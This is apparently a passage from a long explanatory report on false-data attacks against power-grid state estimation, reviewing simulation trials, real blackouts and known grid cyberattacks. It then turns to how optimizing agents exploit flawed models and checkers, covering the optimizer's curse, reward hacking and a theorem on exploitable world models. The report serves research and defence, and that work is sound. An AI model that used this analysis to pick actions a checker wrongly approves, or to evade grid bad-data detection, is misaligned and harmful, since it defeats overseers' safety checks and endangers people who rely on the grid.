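Urbina and colleagues simulated attacks that altered the commands in the frequency-control system, and found that the effect depended heavily on the control rule. When the rule responded only to the present deviation, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz indefinitely. When it also responded to the accumulated deviation, the frequency returned to 60 hertz, although the temporary deviation could still be large. According to the researchers, a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can cause irreparable damage to generators, so an attack may do harm even if the frequency later returns to normal.

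## Trials on control-centre software and simulated grids

The proofs show that false readings can change the estimate without setting off an alarm, but they don't show what a control centre would then do with the estimate. Early trials stopped once the estimate was wrong. In later trials, researchers traced the wrong estimate through contingency analysis and dispatch to the flows on the lines, and found that physical damage was much harder to cause than a wrong estimate.

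### Wrong estimates on standard networks

Liu and colleagues tested their attack on five benchmark power networks with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. They used the linear model, assumed that the attacker knew it exactly, and placed meters on every bus and line, for a total of 1,122 meters on the largest network. An attack counted as successful if it produced a wrong estimate and left the residual unchanged. Nothing in the simulation acted on the estimate, so the trial could not show whether a wrong estimate would lead to an overloaded line.

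The number of meters an attacker needed depended heavily on which ones the attacker controlled. An attacker with a random 30 per cent of the meters could introduce an undetectable error about 60 per cent of the time on the 300-bus network and about 10 per cent of the time on the 118-bus network. An attacker who could choose the meters needed only four on any of the five networks. Most buses connect to only a few others, so a false state at one bus conflicts with the readings of only a few nearby meters.

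With four meters, an attacker can introduce some error into the state estimate, but not necessarily one that serves the attacker's purpose. To falsify any one chosen state variable on the 300-bus network, the attacker needed up to 27 meters. If the rest of the estimate had to stay the same, random sets of 700 meters, more than 60 per cent of the total, let the attacker falsify only 13 to 16 of the roughly 300 state variables.

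### A trial on real control-centre software

Commercial estimators use the nonlinear AC model, which the linear proof does not cover. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) therefore fed false data to a real control-centre software package in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*. The package came with a virtual network of 14 substations and 27 buses, and it detected bad data by finding the largest scaled residual.

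The simulated attacker worked from a rough linear model that left out reactive power, line losses and the current operating state of the grid. But it had detailed knowledge of the network's layout and meters, and access to several substations. The researchers changed the readings directly in the software's database without attempting a break-in, so the trial shows how the software handles false data but not how hard it would be to deliver them.

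The researchers targeted the flow reading for one line, which was rated at 260 megawatts. When they changed only that reading, the software accepted an error of 20 megawatts but detected and deleted the false reading when the error exceeded 30 megawatts. When they changed seven readings from five substations in a coordinated way, the target reading could be wrong by 50, 100 or 150 megawatts without triggering a bad-data alarm. With an error of 150 megawatts, more than half the line's rating, the estimated flow was within 2.5 megawatts of the false reading. At the next step, an error of 200 megawatts, the estimator failed to find a solution.

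The researchers were surprised that such a rough model worked for such large errors. On this network, an AC check did not easily catch false data built on the linear model, at least up to 150 megawatts, which qualifies the report by Jin and colleagues that it does. The software treated all meters as equally accurate, which may have contributed, but the trial did not compare different settings.

Contingency analysis responded to larger falsifications that bad-data detection missed. It gave two warnings both before the attack and with a falsification of 50 megawatts, but 10 at 100 megawatts and 27 at 150. An operator would probably notice such a jump. But the warnings concerned failures that would cause trouble if the false estimate were true, and they did not indicate that the data were false. Teixeira and colleagues point out that the warnings could lead the operator to take corrective action.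 On a secure grid, this might mean changing generator outputs to solve a problem that did not exist.

It is also unclear whether the number of warnings would rise in other cases. The researchers suggest that the increase may have come from the attacker ignoring the link between active and reactive power, but they do not settle the question. The trial ended with the warnings, and no dispatch program or human operator responded to them, so it provides no evidence about physical damage.

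### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

The studies of physical consequences focus on how false data affect dispatch. A control centre knows how much power each generator produces, but it calculates the demand at each bus from the estimated state. False readings can make demand appear to have shifted from one part of the grid to another while the total stays the same. The dispatch program then sets generator outputs to match the apparent demand. Because the real demand has not shifted, the real flows differ from those on the operator's display, and a line that appears to be within its limit may be overloaded.

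Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, simulated this on a 24-bus network. Their dispatch program looked for the cheapest generator outputs that kept every line within its limit while all equipment was working, without considering what would happen after a failure. In the main tests, the attacker could change every reading on the network and was limited only in how far the apparent demand at each bus could differ from the real demand, because operators would notice a large change.

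With the network's normal line ratings, none of the attacks overloaded its target line. When apparent demand could shift by up to 20 per cent, the attacker could not change the flow on any target line by even 1 per cent. At 30 per cent, 12 of the 38 attacks changed the flow by more than 1 per cent. The network keeps spare transmission capacity for reliability, and this absorbed the changes.

Overloads appeared only when the researchers halved every line rating to represent a congested grid. They then tested one of the successful attacks on the more accurate AC model, with demand shifts of up to 30 per cent. The target line exceeded its limit, and so did three others the attacker had not targeted. The AC dispatch program did not always find a solution with the halved ratings, so the researchers raised some of them by hand.

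The 2015 study shows that false data can overload lines under simplified dispatch, but only on a grid that is already short of capacity.

### Why the attacks failed on a larger grid

Sankar and Kosut also worked on *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which tested such attacks against more realistic operations. The study used a synthetic grid on the map of Texas, with 2,000 buses, 432 generators and 3,210 branches (lines or transformers). The simulated control centre ran state estimation, contingency analysis and dispatch in turn. Its dispatch program had to satisfy the N-1 rule, keep generators in reserve and stay within the limits on how fast each one could change its output.

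In the first experiment, the attacker had full data on the network and its generators but assumed that the operator used the simplified dispatch program from the 2015 study. The target was the most heavily loaded branch at the hour of peak demand, when it carried about 77 per cent of its rating. The attacker's calculation predicted an overload for every size of demand shift that the researchers tried, but in the simulation the attack did not change the flow through the branch.

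The attacker had the wrong model of the operator's response. Under the simplified dispatch program, the cheapest solution would already have loaded the branch to its limit. False data that made the branch look less loaded would then have led the program to send more power through it, until the displayed flow was back at the limit and the real flow was above it. The program actually in use had more constraints, and the limit on this branch did not affect its solution. The false data therefore left its choice of generator outputs unchanged. The team tried the five most heavily loaded branches, with similar results.

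An attacker who wants to cause damage thus needs accurate models of both the grid and the control centre. The attacker uses the first to make the false readings consistent with one another, and the second to predict what the false estimate will lead the operator to do. The proof by Liu and colleagues concerns only the grid model. In the Texas experiment, that model was good enough for the false data to pass the residual test, but the attack still achieved nothing.

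### An attacker who knows the operator's methods

An attacker might eventually learn how the control centre works, so Chu and colleagues next assumed that the attacker knew everything about it. This attacker could run the operator's contingency analysis and dispatch program with the same thresholds, reserve rules and generator data. They considered such an attacker very unlikely in practice, but wanted to know whether the grid could withstand one.

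Even this attacker did not overload a line while all equipment was working. No branch was above 90 per cent of its limit before the attack. The team targeted the five most heavily loaded branches and let apparent demand shift by up to 90 per cent, but found no attack that worked. A shift that large would probably set off an alarm at the control centre. An earlier version of the study, *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), also tried a shift of 100 per cent on one branch. The attacker's calculation predicted a flow about 2 per cent above the limit, but the false data also produced 24,773 violations in the operator's contingency analysis. A very large falsification also had a strong effect on contingency analysis in the trial by Teixeira and colleagues.

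The attacker did better with overloads that would occur only after a failure. Before the attack, contingency analysis listed 25 cases in which the failure of one branch would push another above 90 per cent of its limit. The team designed attacks for all 25. In eight, the target branch would exceed its limit if the failure happened, mostly by less than 10 per cent. In one of these, the target would carry 112 per cent of its limit and four other overloads would occur, but the operator's contingency analysis showed no violations.

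An example shows why the N-1 rule has this effect. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, and each can carry 100 megawatts continuously or 115 megawatts for a short time, the ratio the team assumed. If one line fails, the other has to carry everything, so the rule limits the total to 115 megawatts, or 57.5 on each line. Suppose false data then lead the dispatch program to send 10 per cent too much power through the pair. Each line carries about 63 megawatts, well below its continuous limit. But if one fails, the other has to carry 126.5 megawatts, above even its short-term limit.

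The false data have used up the safety margin, but they do no damage unless equipment then fails. The N-1 rule protects the grid even when the false data go undetected, because it keeps the grid far enough from its limits that a moderately wrong dispatch is still safe while all equipment works.

The attacks also required control of many meters. In one example that kept demand shifts within 10 per cent, the attacker had to falsify the state at 250 buses and control the measurements across more than 800, about 40 per cent of the grid. Larger demand shifts sometimes let the attacker use fewer meters, but operators would be more likely to notice them.

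Even an attacker with full knowledge of the operator's methods predicted slightly higher flows than actually occurred. Chu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the attacker used a linear approximation of an AC grid. Another possible reason is that the false data changed the results of the contingency analysis, and therefore the list of limits that the dispatch program had to respect. The attacker had calculated the attack using the list produced by the true data.

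### How strong the Texas result is

In the 2019 and 2020 versions of their study, Chu and colleagues reported the same eight successful attacks out of 25 but interpreted them differently. In 2019 they stressed that attacks could cause overloads after a failure. They considered it plausible that a sophisticated attacker could create the necessary failure, or learn from an insider when one was likely. In 2020 they concluded that physical damage was extremely hard to cause. They argued that anyone able to cause failures could shut down the system by tripping several lines and would not need false data. They added that an overloaded line takes time to heat up and trip, which gives the operator a chance to fix the original failure.

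The 2020 argument is convincing for an attacker who has to cause the failure, but less so for one who can wait for it, since equipment does fail on real grids. The waiting attacker would still need one particular branch to fail and would have to keep the false data consistent until it did. The point about heating assumes that the operator acts in time, which the simulation did not test.

The study also does not establish the worst that such an attacker could do, because its search method is not guaranteed to find the most damaging attack. In some runs, the overload found was smaller when the attacker had more freedom, which could not happen if the search always found the maximum. There may therefore be more than eight successful attacks among the 25 cases, and the failure to find an overload in normal operation does not prove that none is possible.

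The Texas study is also limited because its simulated grid had plenty of spare capacity. The grid's busiest branch was at 77 per cent of its rating at peak demand. Liang and colleagues found overloads only on a congested network, and the Texas study did not test a grid where some lines already run at their limits in normal operation.

In *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures*, Chu, Pinceti and colleagues (2021) describe a fuller software platform that can simulate three grids, the largest with 2,383 buses. It includes an estimator that removes bad data and a dispatch program that models industry practice in more detail. They reach the same conclusion about physical damage, but their attack results come from the 2020 paper, so this is not independent confirmation. All these studies of line overloads, from 2015 to 2021, come from overlapping teams at Arizona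 State University. Sankar and Kosut helped to show the danger under simplified dispatch before they helped to show the limits of that danger, which counts in the later result's favour.

The 2021 paper describes the protection against attacks as a by-product of rules that serve other purposes. An operator who ran the grid closer to its limits to save money might therefore weaken the protection without realising it.

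### Trials from 2025 and 2026

More recent trials address related questions but do not repeat the Texas experiment. Iranpour and Narimani (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks*, compared two attacks on a 39-bus network. One made a chosen line appear overloaded while changing the estimated state as little as possible, and the other did not limit the change. The smaller attack was harder to detect but had less effect on the line flows. This trade-off should apply only to false data that fit the model imperfectly, since an error that fits exactly does not change the residual. Their simulation included neither contingency analysis nor a new dispatch, so it does not test how much protection the N-1 rule gives.

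Leaving a constraint out of a simulation made the attacker look too strong in the Texas study, but it can also make the grid look too resilient. *Exploring the Effects of Load Altering Attacks on Load Frequency Control* (2025) compares a simple simulation with a specialised real-time simulator, using attacks that change the actual demand for power, not the meter readings. The simple simulation assumes unlimited reserves of generating power, so the grid's frequency can return to normal in a way that a real grid with limited reserves might not match.

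Some attacks may also be too fast for contingency analysis and dispatch to matter. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) describes a trial using a real-time hardware simulator and networks of 39 and 118 buses. The false data go to automatic controls that adjust the grid continuously, not to the state estimator. Each test covers at most 20 seconds, less than the interval between runs of MISO's estimator. The Texas study, in which the attacker works through the dispatch program, does not cover such attacks.

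*Time Stepped Cyber Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (2026) simulated false voltage readings on a small 14-bus network. The readings could mislead the operator while the grid itself remained stable. The danger was that they might hide a real problem or create a false alarm.

Harm is also possible without overloads. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes how false data can raise the cost of electricity. If somebody lowers the reported capacity of a group of transmission lines, the dispatch program treats them as congested when they are not. It then uses more expensive generators, which raises prices. The N-1 rule does not prevent this, because the more expensive generator outputs can satisfy every safety limit.

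## Records of real grid failures and attacks

In the trials, researchers always knew how far the estimate was from the truth because they had built the grid themselves. Investigators of a real failure have to reconstruct the truth from recordings, usually after a blackout. Their reports describe several cases in which a model was badly wrong even though nobody was attacking the grid. Attackers have also targeted power systems, but in the best-known cases they took over controls or destroyed equipment and data, which did not require deceiving a state estimator.

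### The stable simulation of August 1996

On 10 August 1996, a 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. The 1,300 megawatts it had carried shifted to other lines, and voltages fell. About five minutes later, two more lines tripped, and 13 generators at one power plant began to shut down one after another. Power swung back and forth across the western grid. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first generator tripped, the lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The grid broke into four separate sections, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

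Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the outage's sequence of failures. They took the starting conditions from control-centre measurements made shortly before the generators began to trip, and used the standard equipment models that utilities across the region had supplied. The simulated grid was stable. Its swings died out, its voltages did not decline, and its frequency dipped only 60 per cent as far as the real frequency had.

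The damping of such swings is positive if they die out and negative if they grow. In the recordings, it was near zero at first, then −2.66 per cent, and −7.62 per cent shortly before the break-up. At that value, each swing is about 60 per cent larger than the one before.

The engineers had to change the model in five ways before it matched the recordings. The standard version oversimplified the controls of a long direct-current line to southern California, whose power swung in reality but stayed constant in the simulation. It left out the automatic control that raises output at selected plants after a loss of generation, as was typical in such studies. Large steam generators in the model responded quickly to a fall in frequency, although some real ones take minutes. The model also lacked the voltage controls of several hydroelectric plants. After these four corrections, the simulated swings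 still died out faster than the real ones, so the engineers added electric motors to the model of customers' demand, because air conditioning and irrigation made up much of the load that day.

The corrected model gave a final damping of −6.35 per cent, close to the recorded value. But a model adjusted in five ways to fit one event may still fail on the next. NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2016), slides from a North American group that works on high-speed grid measurement, makes this point about load models, which represent electricity demand. Engineers can tune them to reproduce past events accurately, but they can predict future events only in principle.

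The state estimator could not have found these errors, because it does not use the models of how generators, controls and motors behave during a disturbance. Only an actual disturbance gives those models a real test. After the outage, the organisation that coordinates the western grid began requiring performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

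### Two lines missing from the record in 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. MISO was then the reliability coordinator for the utility in northern Ohio where the blackout began. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its 2004 final report that MISO's state estimator had been out of effective use for most of that afternoon.

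Shortly after noon, a line in Indiana tripped, but MISO's model still listed it as in service. The readings differed so much from the model that the estimator could not produce a usable solution. An analyst found the mistake and corrected it, but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on. By the time somebody noticed, a line in Ohio had also tripped while the model still listed it as in service, and the estimator failed again. The estimator and the contingency analysis that depends on it returned to normal operation about two minutes before the cascade began.

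In this case the large mismatch correctly showed that something was wrong, and no false picture of the grid passed the consistency check. The harm came from having no usable picture for hours while lines in Ohio were failing. The Ohio utility's alarm software had also stopped working, and its operators did not know. A stricter check would not have helped, because the difficulty was in finding the error and getting the estimator running again.

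### Solar plants that disconnected unexpectedly

In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a transmission line. The line's protection worked as intended, but about 1,200 megawatts of solar generation stopped feeding the grid. NERC's investigation found that many of the plants' inverters, which convert the panels' output to alternating current, had disconnected because a brief voltage distortion made them measure a large fall in frequency. The real frequency had barely moved. Other inverters had paused because the voltage was briefly outside their operating range.

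The cause was the inverters' software and settings, which a grid model represents only if someone has described them correctly. In June 2022, a fault near Odessa, Texas, led to the loss of about 1,700 megawatts of solar output, and NERC again named inaccurate plant models among the problems.

These losses matter because contingency analysis removes only the failed component from the simulated grid and assumes that everything else stays connected. If a single fault also disconnects dozens of solar plants, the real grid loses much more generation than the operator simulated.

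### What the studies missed in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. Enlit, an energy trade publication, reported that the Spanish government's investigation ruled out a cyberattack. A panel of 49 European experts published the final official report in March 2026 and found no single cause. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's presentation of its findings, calls the event Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

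A grid's voltage depends largely on reactive power, and can rise too high when equipment absorbs too little of it. Before each day begins, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calculates which generators need to run to control the voltage. Its own account, *The SO presents its report* (2025), states that these calculations always assumed that every generator complied with the rules.

On the evening before the blackout, a generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run became unavailable, and another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, concluded from security assessments that the grid did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), slides on the panel's earlier factual report. The operator's studies therefore predicted that the grid would be secure without one.

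EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a research institute's study for the electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa, adds that fewer large generators were controlling the voltage than on any other day recorded in 2025. The official reports that EPRI reviewed, which predate the panel's final report, do not state which grid layout the day-ahead studies assumed, so they cannot be used to compare predicted and recorded voltages as Kosterev and colleagues did for 1996.

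Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate on the Iberian grid, and a second episode followed about 15 minutes later. Spanish and French operators stopped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. Both measures raised voltages, which stayed within the permitted range. From 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. The rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less as their output fell, and the voltage rose.

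At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of overvoltage, which removed 355 megawatts of generation. It also removed 165 megavars of reactive power absorption (Albustami and Taha, 2025, *The Iberian Blackout*). The voltage rose further and disconnected more plants, which removed more absorption. Over the next 21 seconds, Spain lost about another 1,650 megawatts in two more groups of disconnections. By three seconds after that, the last alternating-current lines to the rest of the European grid had also disconnected.

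When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435. An accurate reading from the transmission grid would have passed a check against that limit. According to EPRI, the transmission voltage had risen too quickly for the transformers to adjust, so the voltage on the lower-voltage side became excessive and triggered the protection there. Albustami and Taha conclude that keeping transmission voltages within such limits is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

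Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, lists several ways in which equipment behaved differently from what a model based on the rules would predict. The reactive output of several large conventional generators reached the required value less than 75 per cent of the time. Some plants had protection settings that disconnected them at voltages they were supposed to withstand. Many small rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of them. The panel treats these as causes of the blackout, not as mistakes in a particular simulation, but a simulation that assumed compliance or left out the rooftop systems would have been wrong about all of them. The panel recommended that European operators share models of the grid's dynamic behaviour and save a common snapshot of the grid model after any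 major event.

The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica blames generators for failing to control the voltage and for disconnecting when they should not have, and it says the combination of events went far beyond the N-1 rule. EPRI points to long-standing voltage problems in Spain, including swings of around 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes on 22 and 24 April. Red Eléctrica and the companies that paid for EPRI's review all have a clear interest in who is blamed. Whoever was at fault, a model that assumes every generator obeys the rules is wrong if some do not.

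Operators would have had little time to use even a good model. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting the voltage that morning. Control-room simulations typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an operator starts one, so rapid switching can change the grid before the next results are ready. The final cascade took less than half a minute.

### Attacks on industrial and power systems

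Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-documented case of false readings that concealed physical harm. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes how one version recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them to the operators while it interfered with the equipment. The replayed readings agreed with one another because they were once genuine, and the plant had no state estimator of the kind used on grids. Stuxnet therefore confirms that consistent but false readings can mislead operators, but not that anyone has calculated false data to satisfy a grid model.

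In December 2015, attackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They also disabled equipment that the operators needed to see and control their substations, and staff had to restore power by hand. The operators knew that something was wrong, and a 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute and the North American grid's information-sharing centre does not describe a state estimator accepting false readings.

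The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 was also openly destructive. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the country's computer emergency response team, describes damage to control equipment at substations that connect more than 30 wind and solar farms to the grid. The network operator could no longer communicate with the substations or control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. At a large heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data.

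In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that another attack in December 2025 had hit a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. This attack shut down a steam turbine and briefly interrupted the plant's combined production of heat and electricity, although customers did not lose their heating. The attack on the wind and solar farms did not interrupt production. CERT Polska's summaries of the two incidents mention no falsified readings. The network operator was missing data from the substations, and a control centre can recognise missing data at once.

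None of these attacks is known to have involved false data that a state estimator accepted. As of December 2026, no investigation appears to have publicly confirmed such an attack on any power grid.

### What the absence of confirmed cases shows

The absence of confirmed cases is informative only if attacks would probably have come to light. Suppose that each attack has the same independent chance, d, of being discovered and made public. The probability that k attacks all remain unknown is then

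(1 − d)ᵏ

If ten attacks had happened and each had a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the probability that none would be discovered is about 0.1 per cent, so the lack of any known case would be strong evidence that ten attacks had not happened. If the chance of discovery is only 2 per cent, that probability rises to about 82 per cent, and the lack of known cases is very weak evidence.

An attack that caused a large blackout would probably come to light. After the Iberian blackout, the Spanish government's investigators analysed hundreds of gigabytes of data before ruling out a cyberattack. Even then, the expert panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies. An attack would attract far less attention if it only raised the cost of electricity, or if it used up the grid's safety margin, as in the Texas simulations, and no equipment failed while the margin was gone.

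Breaking into substations or a control centre can leave traces on computers and networks, which could expose an attacker even if the false readings are too consistent for the residual to reveal them. Failed attempts should also be easier to notice than successful ones, and attackers who were still learning would probably make some. The lack of public reports of failed attempts is therefore evidence that few people have tried. The evidence is only modest because a clumsy false reading can look like an error from a broken meter, which the software routinely deletes, and because a utility that discovers an attack may keep it secret.

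Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Those in Ukraine could open circuit breakers directly, so they did not need to work out how a dispatch program would respond to false data. Chu and colleagues made the same argument about anyone able to cause equipment failures at will. The argument applies to attackers who want an immediate blackout, but not to those who want to stay hidden or profit from electricity prices.

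### The size of model errors, and who finds them

NASPI names inaccurate models as a contributing factor in a number of North American outages. We can't tell from these records how often a typical model is seriously wrong, because engineers examine models most closely after something has failed. The records are better evidence of where large errors occur. In 1996 the simulation started from an accurate picture of the grid but was wrong about whether the swings that followed would grow or die out. The surprises in California, Texas and Spain were also in how equipment responded to a disturbance, with unexpected losses of hundreds or thousands of megawatts.

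Small errors can also matter when the safety margin is thin. Albustami and Taha designed a check that simulates the voltage at each plant's protection equipment after a possible event, and certifies the event as safe only if no further plant could disconnect. Across 185 events on four simulated networks, it flagged all 55 that were dangerous. When they allowed the voltage at which the protection acts to be uncertain by 1 per cent of the normal voltage, the check could no longer certify any event on two of the networks, and could certify only one on a third. With readings only from the transmission side, it had too little data to reach a conclusion for 98 per cent of the plants. They compared the check with more detailed simulations of the same equipment, so the results do not show how it would perform if the equipment models were wrong.

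An accidental error does harm only if the grid happens to reach a condition in which the error matters. In 1996, reaching that condition took heavy power transfers, several line failures and the loss of 13 generators within minutes. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful action out of 10,000. Operators who choose ten different actions a day, for reasons unrelated to the error, would choose the harmful one about once every three years. An agent that compares all 10,000 actions will choose it on the first day if it serves the agent's goal better than any other approved action.

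The agent can choose a harmful action without knowing that the checker is wrong, as long as the action scores well. Some errors make this more likely. For example, if a model overstates how much power a line can safely carry, the cheapest set of generator outputs may be one that overloads the line. To find the error deliberately, the agent would need evidence from outside the checker's model, because the model does not show which of its predictions are false. Kosterev and colleagues used such evidence to find the errors of 1996, when they compared the simulation with recordings of the real grid.

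## Learning systems that optimize against a model

An agent that chooses whatever a model rates highest will tend to choose options the model overrates. Each rating is the option's true value plus an error, so the option at the top of a long list is usually both good and overrated.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the discussion site EA Forum, quotes an example that James Smith and Robert Winkler published in 2006. Three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the top-rated option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

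The overrating grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the top-rated one is overrated on average by about 1.5 standard deviations of the model's error among 10 options, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. This happens because a wider search picks out more extreme errors, even though the model is no less accurate.

The model overrates its top-rated option most when all the options are equally good. In a correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Suppose the true values of 1,000 options also follow a normal distribution. If they are spread as widely as the errors, the top-rated option has a rating about 4.6 above the average, and the model overrates it by about 2.3. If they are spread three times as widely, the top-rated option's true value is about 9.2 above the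 average, and the model overrates it by only 1.0.

Choosing by a flawed model can be much better than choosing at random. It works badly when large errors are more common than large differences in true value, for example when a model is accurate almost everywhere but very wrong in a few unusual conditions. A wider search then finds more of those conditions, so the highest rating keeps rising while the true value of the chosen option does not.

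A similar effect occurs when a checker only accepts or rejects. Suppose a power line has a limit of 100 megawatts, and the model's predicted flows are typically off by 2 megawatts in either direction. Most sets of generator outputs leave the line so far below its limit that this error doesn't matter. But if the cheapest power has to travel along this line, an optimizer will raise the predicted flow to exactly 100 megawatts, and the real flow will be above the limit about half the time.

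Testing the model on past data may not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a simplified case in which an analyst uses a model to choose the level of a treatment. The model is very accurate on past data, the past treatments were assigned at random, and the analyst keeps separate data for evaluation. The chosen treatment achieves at least half of the best possible outcome by the model's estimate, but nothing in reality. The model is wrong only where data are sparse, and the optimization selects a treatment level in that region.

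### When a model ranks two policies in the wrong order

The optimizer's curse concerns averages. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, ask whether an imperfect model can ever be safe to optimize against, whichever policies the agent compares. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Let J(π) be the true value of policy π and Ĵ(π) the value that the model predicts. An agent can exploit the model if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

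J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Here, a model is unsafe if it ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. Only the order matters, so a model that overrates every policy by 5 points is still safe. A model that predicts values of 10 and 9 for two policies whose true values are 8 and 9 is unsafe because it ranks the worse policy first, even though neither prediction is off by more than 2.

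The main theorem applies when the agent can adjust at least one of its policies slightly in every direction, by making each action in each state a little more or less likely. Such an agent can exploit any model that doesn't rank all its policies in the same order as their real values. The theorem excludes the trivial case where all policies have the same value, either in reality or according to the model.

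The proof considers small adjustments to a policy. If the adjustment that raises the true value fastest differs from the one that raises the predicted value fastest, some adjustment raises one value and lowers the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after it in the wrong order. Otherwise, there is a region where every small adjustment moves both values in the same direction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the model must then rank all policies correctly. In a finite system, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one region extends to all the others.

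The theorem still holds if the agent is limited to good policies, meaning all policies whose value is within some fixed amount of the best, however small that amount is.

Exploitation is unavoidable only in the sense that some pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order. The two policies may differ negligibly in value, and the theorem does not show that an agent would find them or that choosing the worse one would cause harm.

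Bhamidipaty and colleagues modelled their definition on an earlier one for reward hacking, in which the predictions are right but the reward function, the rule that scores the results, is wrong. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that reward hacking is just as hard to avoid on large sets of policies. But they also showed that for a finite list of policies, under mild conditions, some imperfect reward function never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it may rate the two as equal.

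No such guarantee exists for models. The counterexample is a task with three policies. Under any model, one policy always earns the maximum reward, one never earns anything, and the third falls in between. Every model therefore ranks the three correctly, so there is no model that ranks them imperfectly but is still safe. This failure of the guarantee is harmless, because no model could mislead an agent in that task. Nobody has yet found general conditions that would make a finite list of policies safe.

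Models are harder to analyse than reward functions because a model's probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to one, whereas a designer can set each reward to any number. An error in one prediction also changes all later predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but the reverse is not true. For example, if rewards depend only on the agent's action, a wrong reward function can still mislead the agent, but a wrong prediction of what happens next makes no difference.

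### The safe planning horizon

Because small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define exploitation with a tolerance, ε. Under this definition, one policy must be better in reality by more than ε, and the other must be better in the model by more than ε. They then calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal becomes possible.

The answer depends on δ, the model's largest error in a single step. For every state and action, the model gives probabilities for what happens next, and δ is the most by which it misstates the probability of any set of outcomes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. If each further step multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. According to a known result called the simulation lemma, the predicted value of any policy differs from its true value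 by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

A reversal larger than ε on both sides requires two errors that add up to more than 2ε. It is therefore impossible as long as B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Suppose ε is 1, the most an agent can earn in one step. If the model's probabilities are off by at most 1 per cent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If they are off by at most 0.01 per cent, it is 101 steps. Reducing the maximum error a hundredfold therefore lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead.

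No better general bound is possible, because some models become exploitable as soon as the horizon exceeds H. In the proof's example, one of two actions has a small chance of leading to a state with no further reward and no way out, but the model assigns that chance to the other action. Many other models with the same largest error would be safe over longer horizons.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice because δ covers every state and action, including untested ones. If a model is perfect except in one situation, where it predicts the wrong outcome with certainty, δ is 1 and the safe horizon in the example falls to 2 steps. Good average accuracy on past data does not rule out such an error.

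The result also assumes a finite number of states and an agent that observes the current state exactly. A power grid has continuous voltages, and its control centre can only estimate them. The error measure δ suits such a system poorly, because if a model predicts a single value for a voltage, δ is 1 whether the prediction is off by 0.01 or 50 kilovolts.

### Agents trained inside a learned simulator

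Predicted and real performance can differ widely, as a well-known early case shows. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of a task in the video game Doom, with the player acting at random. They trained neural networks on these recordings to imitate the game, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

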